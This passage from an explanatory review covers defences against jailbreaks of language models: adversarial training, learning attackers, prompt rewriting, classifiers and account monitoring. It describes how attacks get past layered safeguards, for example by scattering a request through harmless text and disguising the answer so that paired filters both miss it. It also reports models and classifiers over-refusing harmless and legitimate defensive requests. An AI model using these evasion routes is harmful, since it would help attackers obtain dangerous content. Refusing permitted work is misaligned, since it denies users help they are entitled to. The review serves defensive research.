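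However, the test accounts only for chance in the choice of requests, and the model was trained only once. The same kind of training lowered AutoDAN's success rate on all five other models that Dékány and colleagues tried. On Qwen2.5-32B, it also worked poorly against persuasive rewording, the attack used in training, which still succeeded 35% of the time. If the model had traded resistance to AutoDAN for resistance to rewording, it should have resisted rewording well. Training may instead have weakened the model's refusals in general, perhaps through the ordinary conversations in the training data. Training on those conversations alone, with several random seeds, would test this explanation. MixAT did not have this problem on the same model, where AutoDAN succeeded on 0% of requests and at least one attack succeeded on 7.5%.

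### The cost in refusals and training time

MixAT reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Zephyr answered from 98.8% to 74.0%, and DualAT reduced it to 47.2%. Much of the difference between the two methods could be due to chance, because three MixAT models trained with different random seeds answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the requests. All three had the same at-least-one attack success rate, 12.5%, so a developer could train several copies and keep the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests, after checking it on fresh requests.

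The other models scored lower than 74.0%. After MixAT, Llama-3-8B answered 40.0% of the harmless requests, Qwen2.5-14B 40.4% and Qwen2.5-32B 47.2%, though all three had answered at least 98% before. Scores for conversation quality also fell, from 85.3 to 62.3 on Qwen2.5-14B. Scores on multiple-choice exams hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at exams would miss these declines.

The version with noise on every rewording answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless requests and was about as robust as ordinary MixAT. It may have refused so few because XSTest's requests are short and plain, and this version learned to refuse only persuasively reworded requests. It might refuse many harmless requests written in a persuasive style, but XSTest doesn't test this.

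Some over-refusal may come from the wording of the refusals in the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that leaving the refusal statement out of safety-training answers reduces false refusals, with comparable safety on four jailbreak-style benchmarks. MixAT would be a good candidate for this change because it trains on one fixed refusal.

Developers can also adjust the balance after training. Dékány and colleagues left the original weights $W_0$ alone and trained two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product they add to the weights:

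$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 caused heavy over-refusal.

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) adjust the model's activations while it is running to reduce refusals of harmless requests. When a probe on the activations detects a harmless request that seems harmful, the method shifts the activations towards those of ordinary requests, which makes the model less likely to refuse. A harmful request disguised as one of these borderline cases might trigger the same shift, so it would be important to test the method against an attacker who knows about it.

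Adding suffixes to the training mix makes training much slower. Dékány and colleagues used them in only 10% of the mix and shortened each suffix search from 500 steps to 100. Even so, training Zephyr on one graphics processor took 16 hours instead of about two, and the estimated cost rose from $10.60 to $80.20.

Preparing all the attacks in advance, against the untrained model, gives less protection. It raised MixAT's at-least-one rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. These attacks stay the same as the model changes, so training may fix the weaknesses they exploit but miss others.

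### Training data that combines known tactics

Developers can also prepare a much larger and more varied set of attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did this by collecting tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots and combining several in one prompt. The resulting data set, WildJailbreak, draws on about 5,700 clusters of tactics and contains about 262,000 prompts with answers, according to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026). It includes plain and disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones in structure or style. The harmless prompts are meant to keep a model from learning to refuse a prompt because of its form.

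WildTeaming combines requests and tactics at random, according to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* counts about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, which give more than 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics. Even if every prompt in WildJailbreak used a different combination, the data would cover fewer than one in 30 million of them.

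Such low coverage would not matter if training on some combinations also protected a model against others. A developer could test this by holding some pairs out of training. Suppose the training data pair tactics A and B each with C and D, but never with each other. If the model resists A and B separately and resists the trained pairs, but fails when A and B are combined, its protection has not carried over to that combination. Holding out a tactic entirely would instead test whether protection extends to an unfamiliar attack. A random split between training and test prompts usually tests neither, because most tactics will appear in both sets.

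*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. One copy of the model receives the plain request and refuses, and another learns to give the same refusal to the jailbreak version. The jailbreak experiment trains on 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks written by PAIR and tests on 100 other requests in the same format. Success therefore shows that the training works on new requests, but not that it works on new attack types or combinations.

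A model that learns to attack could produce more varied attacks, but if it is trained alone, it may repeat a few successful patterns. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that such an attacker's prompts converged on themes such as disinformation campaigns. When one model trained as both attacker and defender, the attacks stayed diverse, probably because the attacker is no longer rewarded for a pattern once the defender has learned to resist it.

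Developers can also give more weight to the hardest examples they already have. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by changing the loss and leaves the attacks unchanged. This shifts the focus of training from the average attack towards the worst one, but it can't add new types of attack.

### MixAT against an unfamiliar attack

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested MixAT with suffixes against an attack not used in its training. The attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given the start of a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes prompts that might naturally have come before that answer. Many of these prompts work on several models, which suggests they don't depend on one model's peculiarities.

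The attack succeeded on 77% of 100 requests to a MixAT-trained Llama-3-8B and on 75% of requests to a MixAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B. No other attack in the test succeeded against either model more than 5% of the time. The low at-least-one rates in the original paper therefore depended on which attacks it tested.

Hu and colleagues then built Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which adds embedding noise to prompts from the diffusion model. DAT has the same structure as MixAT but uses a different source of prompts. The table gives success rates on Llama-3-8B, in percent.

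| Trained on | Suffix | PAIR | Random text changes | Diffusion prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Noise only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |

DAT's at-least-one rate was less than half of MixAT's, and on Qwen2.5-14B the difference was larger, 18% compared with 75%. But DAT trained on prompts from the method that produced the strongest test attack. Against the other attacks, it did about as well as MixAT or slightly worse. The comparison shows that training on an attack type helps a great deal against that type, as the Zephyr results had suggested, but it doesn't show that DAT would resist an unfamiliar attack better than MixAT would.

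As with MixAT, the combination worked better than either part alone. Training with only noise or only diffusion prompts left an at-least-one rate of 88%, while training with both reduced it to 36%. This test used different prompts, requests and attacks, so the MixAT result is less likely to have depended on the particular 40 requests it was tested on.

Training on more effective prompts also made models more resistant. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful request, then trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, compared with 39% for the other. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave 46%. A developer who wants to include combinations in training should therefore check that they work on the untrained model, especially since many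 pairs of transformations are less effective than the individual transformations.

DAT did not reduce over-refusal. On Llama-3-8B, it answered 46.4% of XSTest requests, the same as noise training alone and fewer than the original model's 66.0%. Dékány and colleagues reported 98.0% for the same original model, so the two papers must score XSTest differently, and scores should be compared only within each paper.

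### Attacking the model from inside

Latent adversarial training changes the activations in the model's deeper layers instead of its input. It first searches for a change that makes the model give a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. In a typical set-up, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the search takes 16 gradient steps and changes the embeddings and the activations of three inner layers.

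Latent training could spare a developer from listing every prompt if many prompts produce similar disturbances. Results so far are mixed. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, a published latent-trained version of Llama-3-8B had a higher at-least-one rate than MixAT (40% compared with 25%) but answered more harmless requests (63.6% compared with 40.0%). When they retrained it from the public code, the at-least-one rate was 67.5%. The diffusion attack later succeeded on 94% of requests to a latent-trained Llama-3-8B.

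Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier methods are too narrow because each simulates only one kind of failure. Some push the model towards a fixed harmful answer. Others move the activations along the single direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which mostly produces direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead to answers written as code, as role-play or in another language.

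Their method learns many disturbances at once. It adds a direction $v_k$ to the activations in an early layer and measures the average shift $c_k$ that this causes in a later layer, over a batch of harmful requests. It then chooses all the directions together to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This quantity satisfies

$$\|C\|_*\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|_2$$

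and equals the sum on the right only when all the shifts are perpendicular to one another. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only about 1.41 if they are identical. Maximising it therefore favours shifts that are both large and different. No one has to specify a harmful answer or a jailbreak tactic. The learned directions produced, among other things, role-play, code and answers in several languages.

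Chen and colleagues compared the method with four earlier ones on seven attacks, using an average harmfulness score from 0 to 100 instead of a success rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, the earlier methods reduced the score for suffix attacks from 49.9 to between 4.0 and 6.9. They reduced the score for CodeChameleon only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, even though one of them, DAT, uses a broader set of prompts. The new method reduced the CodeChameleon score to 6.3. Results on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were similar.

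To explain the improvement, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with disturbances in no directions, one direction, the 64 most dissimilar directions, and all 512 directions. The version trained with 64 directions did as well as the version trained with 512, and both did clearly better than the version trained with one. These results show that one direction is too few and several hundred are unnecessary. Chen and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the directions matters more than their number, but separating the two effects would require a version trained with 64 similar or randomly chosen directions.

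The new method refused 12.5% of harmless borderline requests on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 5.6% for the original model and at least 15.4% for the earlier methods. On Mistral-7B, three of the earlier methods refused fewer of these requests than the new one did. The requests come from OR-Bench, which also supplied some of the training data, so over-refusal on other kinds of harmless request could be higher. The comparison also tested the seven attacks one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a prompt that is both in code and in another language would succeed.

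*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains a model on general personality traits instead of lists of harms or attacks. It reports robustness comparable to that of latent training while using a thousandth as many examples.

### An attacker that learns

Testing with fixed attack algorithms can make any of these defences look stronger than it is. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model separately against each defence, with a judge's verdict as the reward. The attacker kept a memory of its most successful prompts and could draw on existing collections of jailbreaks, including WildJailbreak, so it could combine tactics. It could also write the first few words of the target's answer, which many chat products don't allow.

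The experiments tested two kinds of training. One directly lowers the probability of known harmful answers. The other, called circuit breaking, changes the model's internal representations of harmful text so that the model can't continue producing it. Each was then combined with "honeypots", answers that sound harmful but contain nothing usable. The model is also trained to avoid honeypots, but to give one rather than a usable harmful answer if its defence fails. The table shows the learning attacker's success rates, averaged over four judges.

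| Defence | Llama-3 8B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| Lower probability of harmful answers | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| The same with honeypots | 59.9 | 53.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 47.4 | 72.8 |
| The same with honeypots | 54.6 | 55.1 |

The judges disagreed widely. For circuit breaking on Llama-3, the rate ranged from 12.7% with a judge that required usable detail to 98.0% with a more lenient one. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker would get real help. Human raters did find the answers less useful for causing harm when honeypots were used. For circuit breaking on Qwen-3, their ratings fell from 1.95 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 4.

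Simko and colleagues chose the settings for their honeypots by testing against attacks on the embeddings. Under those attacks, adding honeypots to circuit breaking on Llama-3 lowered the attack success rate from 51.8% to 46.5%. Against the learning attacker, the same settings raised it from 47.4% to 54.6%. A developer who had tested only with embedding attacks would have chosen the defence that was weaker against the learning attacker.

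The main tests of MixAT and DAT did not use an attacker that learns across many requests, so their at-least-one rates may be too optimistic. To compare MixAT and DAT fairly with Simko and colleagues' defences, researchers would have to train such an attacker against each model and let it combine the attack types the model was trained on. This combination matters because a model trained on single rewordings and suffixes may not resist a prompt that contains both.

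## Adding filters and other layers around the model

The developer of a hosted chatbot can add software around the model that changes a prompt before the model reads it, blocks the prompt or the answer, and monitors an account over weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a system for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI rates as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws unaided. The system combines trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later review of conversations to find misuse. Each layer stops different types of attack, and an attacker who combines types may get past several layers with one prompt.

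### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest rewriting is decoding, in which a program recognises encodings such as Base64 or reversed text and passes a plain version to the filters. This removes the encodings on the program's list, but it misses any cipher that the model can read and the program can't. It also does nothing about role-play or rewording, so when someone enciphers a story, the next layer still has to deal with the story. A decoder can handle stacked encodings by stripping one at a time until the text stops changing. It then needs only 20 rules to cover the 380 ordered pairs formed by the 20 reversible transformations in Huang's test. This fails if the decoder recognises a cipher only by getting readable English out of it, because removing the outer encoding leaves text that is still encoded.

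Paraphrasing has a language model restate the prompt. It should break optimised suffixes, which depend on exact characters, but a fictional frame can survive because it is part of the prompt's meaning. Niloy and Rahaman tested paraphrasing on ten encoded and ten role-play prompts, using the attacked model as its own paraphraser. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B it rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of only two prompts, so paraphrasing may have had no effect there.

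The drop in successful jailbreak prompts on Llama, from nine to one, is unlikely to be chance. But these figures come from Niloy and Rahaman's defective phrase-matching judge, so some of the nine may have been refusals. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests in any form did at least as well, reducing the attack success rate to 5% on Llama and 10% on Mistral without an extra call to the model. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how many harmless requests that instruction made the models refuse.

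Other defences alter the prompt without rewording it. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) insert punctuation at a few places in every prompt. They chose the places and characters by genetic programming, which produces new rules from the most successful earlier ones. They tested a single rule on 33 open models and 22 attack types. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is full compliance with the harmful request, the most common score fell from 10 to 2. The average quality score for answers to short harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35.

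Some attacks still got fully harmful answers, even though none of the attackers knew about the defence. An attacker who learned the rule for inserting punctuation could search for prompts that still work with the punctuation added. Reš and colleagues do not claim that the method stops such an attacker, and they recommend it as one layer among several. Against a combined prompt, the method may disrupt a fragile suffix but leave the role-play around it intact.

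### Sorting prompts by attack type

A defender could also identify the attack type and pass the input to a defence built for it. Tramèr and Boneh suggest this for rotated images, which can be recognised by their black corners. Sending each image to the matching defence gives an average accuracy of about 77% across noise and rotation, the highest possible with their specialised defences. They note that this doesn't necessarily give the best worst-case accuracy.

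An attacker who can choose between noise and rotation wins on a picture if either specialist fails on it. The noise specialist failed on 29.0% of noisy pictures and the rotation specialist on 17.4% of rotated ones. Accuracy against this attacker is 71.0% if those failures overlap as much as possible, but $100-29.0-17.4=53.6\%$ if they fall on different pictures. Worst-case training reached 65.7%, so sorting could do better or much worse, and a defender can't tell which from its average accuracy.

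Combining the attacks defeats the sorting. Suppose an attacker rotates a picture just enough to leave black corners and then adds noise. Because of the corners, the system sends the picture to the classifier specialized for rotation, whose accuracy under noise was 0.0%. The attack can therefore succeed even if the rotation alone wouldn't fool any classifier.

The same thing can happen with prompts. One filter might decode ciphers and check the result for plainly worded harmful requests, while another looks for harmful requests inside stories. A story written in cipher fits both descriptions. If the sorter sends it to the cipher filter, that filter decodes it but wasn't trained to check stories. Sending it to the story filter doesn't work either, because that filter can't decode ciphers.

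Running the filters in sequence helps here because the story filter then receives the decoded text. If each filter checks only the original prompt, they all fail, each for its own reason. A defender who can't predict the order would have to run every filter on every intermediate version. Each extra check can wrongly refuse a harmless prompt, as in the two-cue example, which limits how many checks the defender can add.

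### Classifiers before and after the model

Most filters in use are classifiers that look for forbidden subject matter rather than particular attack types. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built two. Its researchers wrote lists of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a model without safety training write example prompts and answers for both lists. They then produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing the originals, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and combining these changes, so the classifiers trained on combined attacks from the start.

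The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. It can catch a forbidden request inside a role-play or after a long run of examples, as long as the topic stays recognisable. It is weakest against requests reworded to resemble ordinary questions and requests split into scattered pieces. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier would not recognise a harmful answer written in that code.

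The next layer is the model's own refusal. A small filter may miss a disguised request because it can't decode it, but the model has to decode the request to act on it, so attackers can't exploit the same gap. However, most published jailbreaks were designed to beat this layer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the share getting through from 41% to 8.5% before any classifier acts.

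After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. Suffixes and many-example prompts may make a model comply, but the answer is usually still plainly harmful, so the classifier can catch it. It misses answers that are written in a code it can't decode or that replace dangerous names with innocent ones.

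In the main test of the early version, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for deployment. In a later post, Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak (a method that works on most questions in a domain) found in a bug bounty on this first generation of classifiers.

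Smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted topics raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues used these classifiers in one of the few direct tests of filters against combined attacks. They asked chemical weapons questions using jailbreaks they built by chaining simpler techniques, as Doumbouya and colleagues had done. On 5,681 attempts using techniques left out of the classifiers' training, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

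The test may overstate how strong the filters are. Most of the attacks were fixed in advance and didn't change after a refusal, and the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds using the same jailbreak collection that the test attempts came from. The headline rate covers the whole collection, so it doesn't show whether longer chains did better than short ones.

### When layers miss the same attacks

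Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, and the system refuses any request that either layer refuses. If their misses are independent, both layers miss $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of attacks. If their misses have correlation $\rho$, Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula adds $9\rho$ percentage points to that share. Correlated layers' wrong refusals also overlap more, so the system refuses fewer harmless requests in total.

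| Correlation between the layers' errors | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.3, nearly four times as many attacks get through as with no correlation, while false refusals hardly fall.

A filter can miss the same attacks as the model even when it is separate software. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has pointed out that the classifiers guarding its Claude Fable 5 model are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable them. That is an advantage, but a prompt whose topic is hard to recognise may still get past both.

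Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer added, using a sample of prompts from a red-teaming exercise in which people tried to break the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The starting rates are low because many participants had changed the questions so much that answering them was no longer useful to an attacker.

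The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past everything else. Determining whether the two classifiers' misses were independent would also require the output classifier's miss rate without the input classifier. If that rate were also about a quarter, the misses were independent, but if it were much lower, the two classifiers tended to miss the same attacks.

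Low correlation between the classifiers' misses on single attacks can also be misleading. For example, an input classifier might miss every request split into pieces and nothing else, while the output classifier misses every answer in coded language and nothing else. If these are two of ten equally common attack types, each classifier misses 10% of attacks, but no single type gets past both. Testing one type at a time would therefore give an attack success rate of 0%, lower than the 1% expected if the misses were independent. Yet a prompt that splits the request and also asks for a coded answer would get past both classifiers every time, provided the model can still follow it.

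### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The real system had very similar weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack on a pair of separate input and output classifiers. One scatters the pieces of a request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. The other makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody can interpret it without seeing the prompt. Attackers could combine the two, using the first to get past the input classifier and the second to get past the output classifier.

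Such disguises reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's ability less.

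The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes. An innocent name for a dangerous chemical looks harmless in the answer alone, but the prompt may explain the substitution. Scattered pieces of a harmful request are also easier to recognise once the model starts putting them together. The researchers used their existing input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training.

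Four systems were compared by red-teaming. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Costs in the table are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
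| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the older pair. But with 13 vulnerabilities against 2, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally vulnerable. For the last system, the probability is about 15%. The participants' effort also suggests that the exchange classifier was harder to break. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each, while only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

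The last two systems save money by running an expensive classifier only on traffic that a cheap one flags. In the third system, the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one and sends it about 10% of traffic, so the total cost is $\tfrac13+\tfrac1{10}\approx43\%$ of the cost of running the large one on everything.

In this arrangement, the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attack that gets past the first stage, which uses less compute, never reaches the second. Unlike adding a layer that can block on its own, this increases missed attacks and reduces false refusals. Two stages that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19% if their misses were independent, while false refusals would nearly vanish. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges on slight evidence. In the last system, it passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses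 0.05%, fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on.

The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's own activations at each token. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. When the sum is high enough, a separate classifier evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45.

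On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, at the same false refusal rate. The probe may help because it uses the model's internal representation of the prompt, which can capture disguised requests that a smaller classifier can't decode. That would narrow the gap in ability between filter and model that some of the impossibility proofs depend on.

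In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that got the last system to answer all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme hadn't found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find such an attack is therefore only weak evidence that a more capable group would also fail.

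The refusal rate of 0.05% is also an average over all users. If 1% of requests were about chemistry and all the refusals were among them, 5% of chemistry requests would be refused. Sharma and colleagues did find that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

### Watching accounts and repairing gaps

Filters that check one exchange at a time can't detect that someone has tried fifty variations of the same request. Account-level monitoring can, which makes it possible to limit the number of tries. If each try independently has a 1.4% chance of success, suspending the account after five failures holds the attacker's overall chance to about 7%, compared with 30% over 25 tries. However, an attacker may open another account.

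Monitoring across conversations can also reveal an attacker who collects harmless-looking pieces of a harmful answer separately. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI has widened the context it monitors and makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests. An attack that combines several types in a single successful prompt leaves less evidence, and monitoring will detect it mainly through earlier failed attempts.

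This layer requires storing conversations, which reduces users' privacy. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 must accept 30 days of data retention. Access control is a related measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

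After someone finds a new attack, a developer can retrain a classifier much faster than the whole model. In July, Anthropic (2026) responded to a reported bypass of Fable 5 by training an improved classifier to block the behaviour in the report. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme and retests Astra on the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Such repairs may block only the reported attack. It would make sense to retest each old jailbreak combined with every other known transformation, since a patch that detects a role-play in English may miss the same role-play in cipher.

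Known weaknesses can also become more serious in combination. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks allows a higher rating when a jailbreak links with other unrepaired ones and the combined risk is materially worse. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to repair first, because a gap in the input filter may seem minor until someone finds a matching gap in the output filter.

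### Tests of deployed systems

Government testers have found that strong safeguards now take far longer to break. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute researcher Davies (2025), gives the times as 10 minutes for one model and 7 hours for the other. The institute still managed to jailbreak every system it tested.

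The protection was uneven. Davies gives about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so developers seem to have concentrated their filters on the most serious subjects. General ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance ($R^2=0.097$), and Davies credits the gains to engineering effort. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise, and whoever runs such a model can leave out the filters around it.

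More recent tests have gone better for defenders. Anthropic says the US government, the AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak by the time of writing. But hours of human testing may not show how well the safeguards would resist an automated attacker. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

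The classifiers achieved these results partly by refusing legitimate requests. Besides the cybersecurity requests Anthropic wants to block, they refuse many harmless or low-risk ones that look similar, which Anthropic describes as a "safety margin." Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin also affects what counts as a successful jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the bypass reported in July unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifiers had blocked as a precaution. A tester would record that as a success if they counted every blocked request that got through, but not if they counted only dangerous answers.

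OpenAI's account of Astra shows why refusals by the model and interruptions by the system should be measured separately. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra refuses fewer requests unnecessarily than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe requests more safely. But OpenAI expected the safeguards as a whole to interfere with legitimate work more at launch than it ultimately intends, because the extra checks can slow, pause or stop that work.

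### Choices for the system as a whole

An attacker can apply any number of transformations to a prompt, but the answer still has to contain something the attacker can use. Checking answers can therefore stop types of attack that the defender did not anticipate. The check should have access to the prompt, since a disguised answer may make sense only when read with it. Checking prompts is still worthwhile because it can stop an attack before the model reveals anything.

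The system's responses should also not reveal which layer blocked a request, since an attacker could then work on that layer next. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack aimed at all the layers can defeat a layered system that stops ordinary jailbreaks. The paper recommends making every refusal look alike, whether it comes from a classifier or the model. One way is to have the model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. The paper also recommends running a blocked request through the remaining stages, so that the response time doesn't reveal where it was blocked. This should add little computation in ordinary use, since filters block few requests.

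When different layers give similar refusals, honest users can't tell whether to reword a question or ask for special access. A developer could let them appeal without revealing which layer refused the request.

McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to keep their safeguard models and closely related models private, because attackers can practise on any that are public. Training a filter on private data makes it less similar to the models an attacker could practise on instead.

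Finally, developers need to test the whole system, because some faults are in how the layers connect. One attack in Sharma and colleagues' exercise seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answers. A mistake in the surrounding software, which testing the classifier alone would not have found, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

During such tests, the developer should record every layer's verdict on every prompt, even after one layer has blocked it. The records show which pairs of layers miss the same attacks. They also show where each layer fails on its own, so the tester can choose which attack types to combine next.
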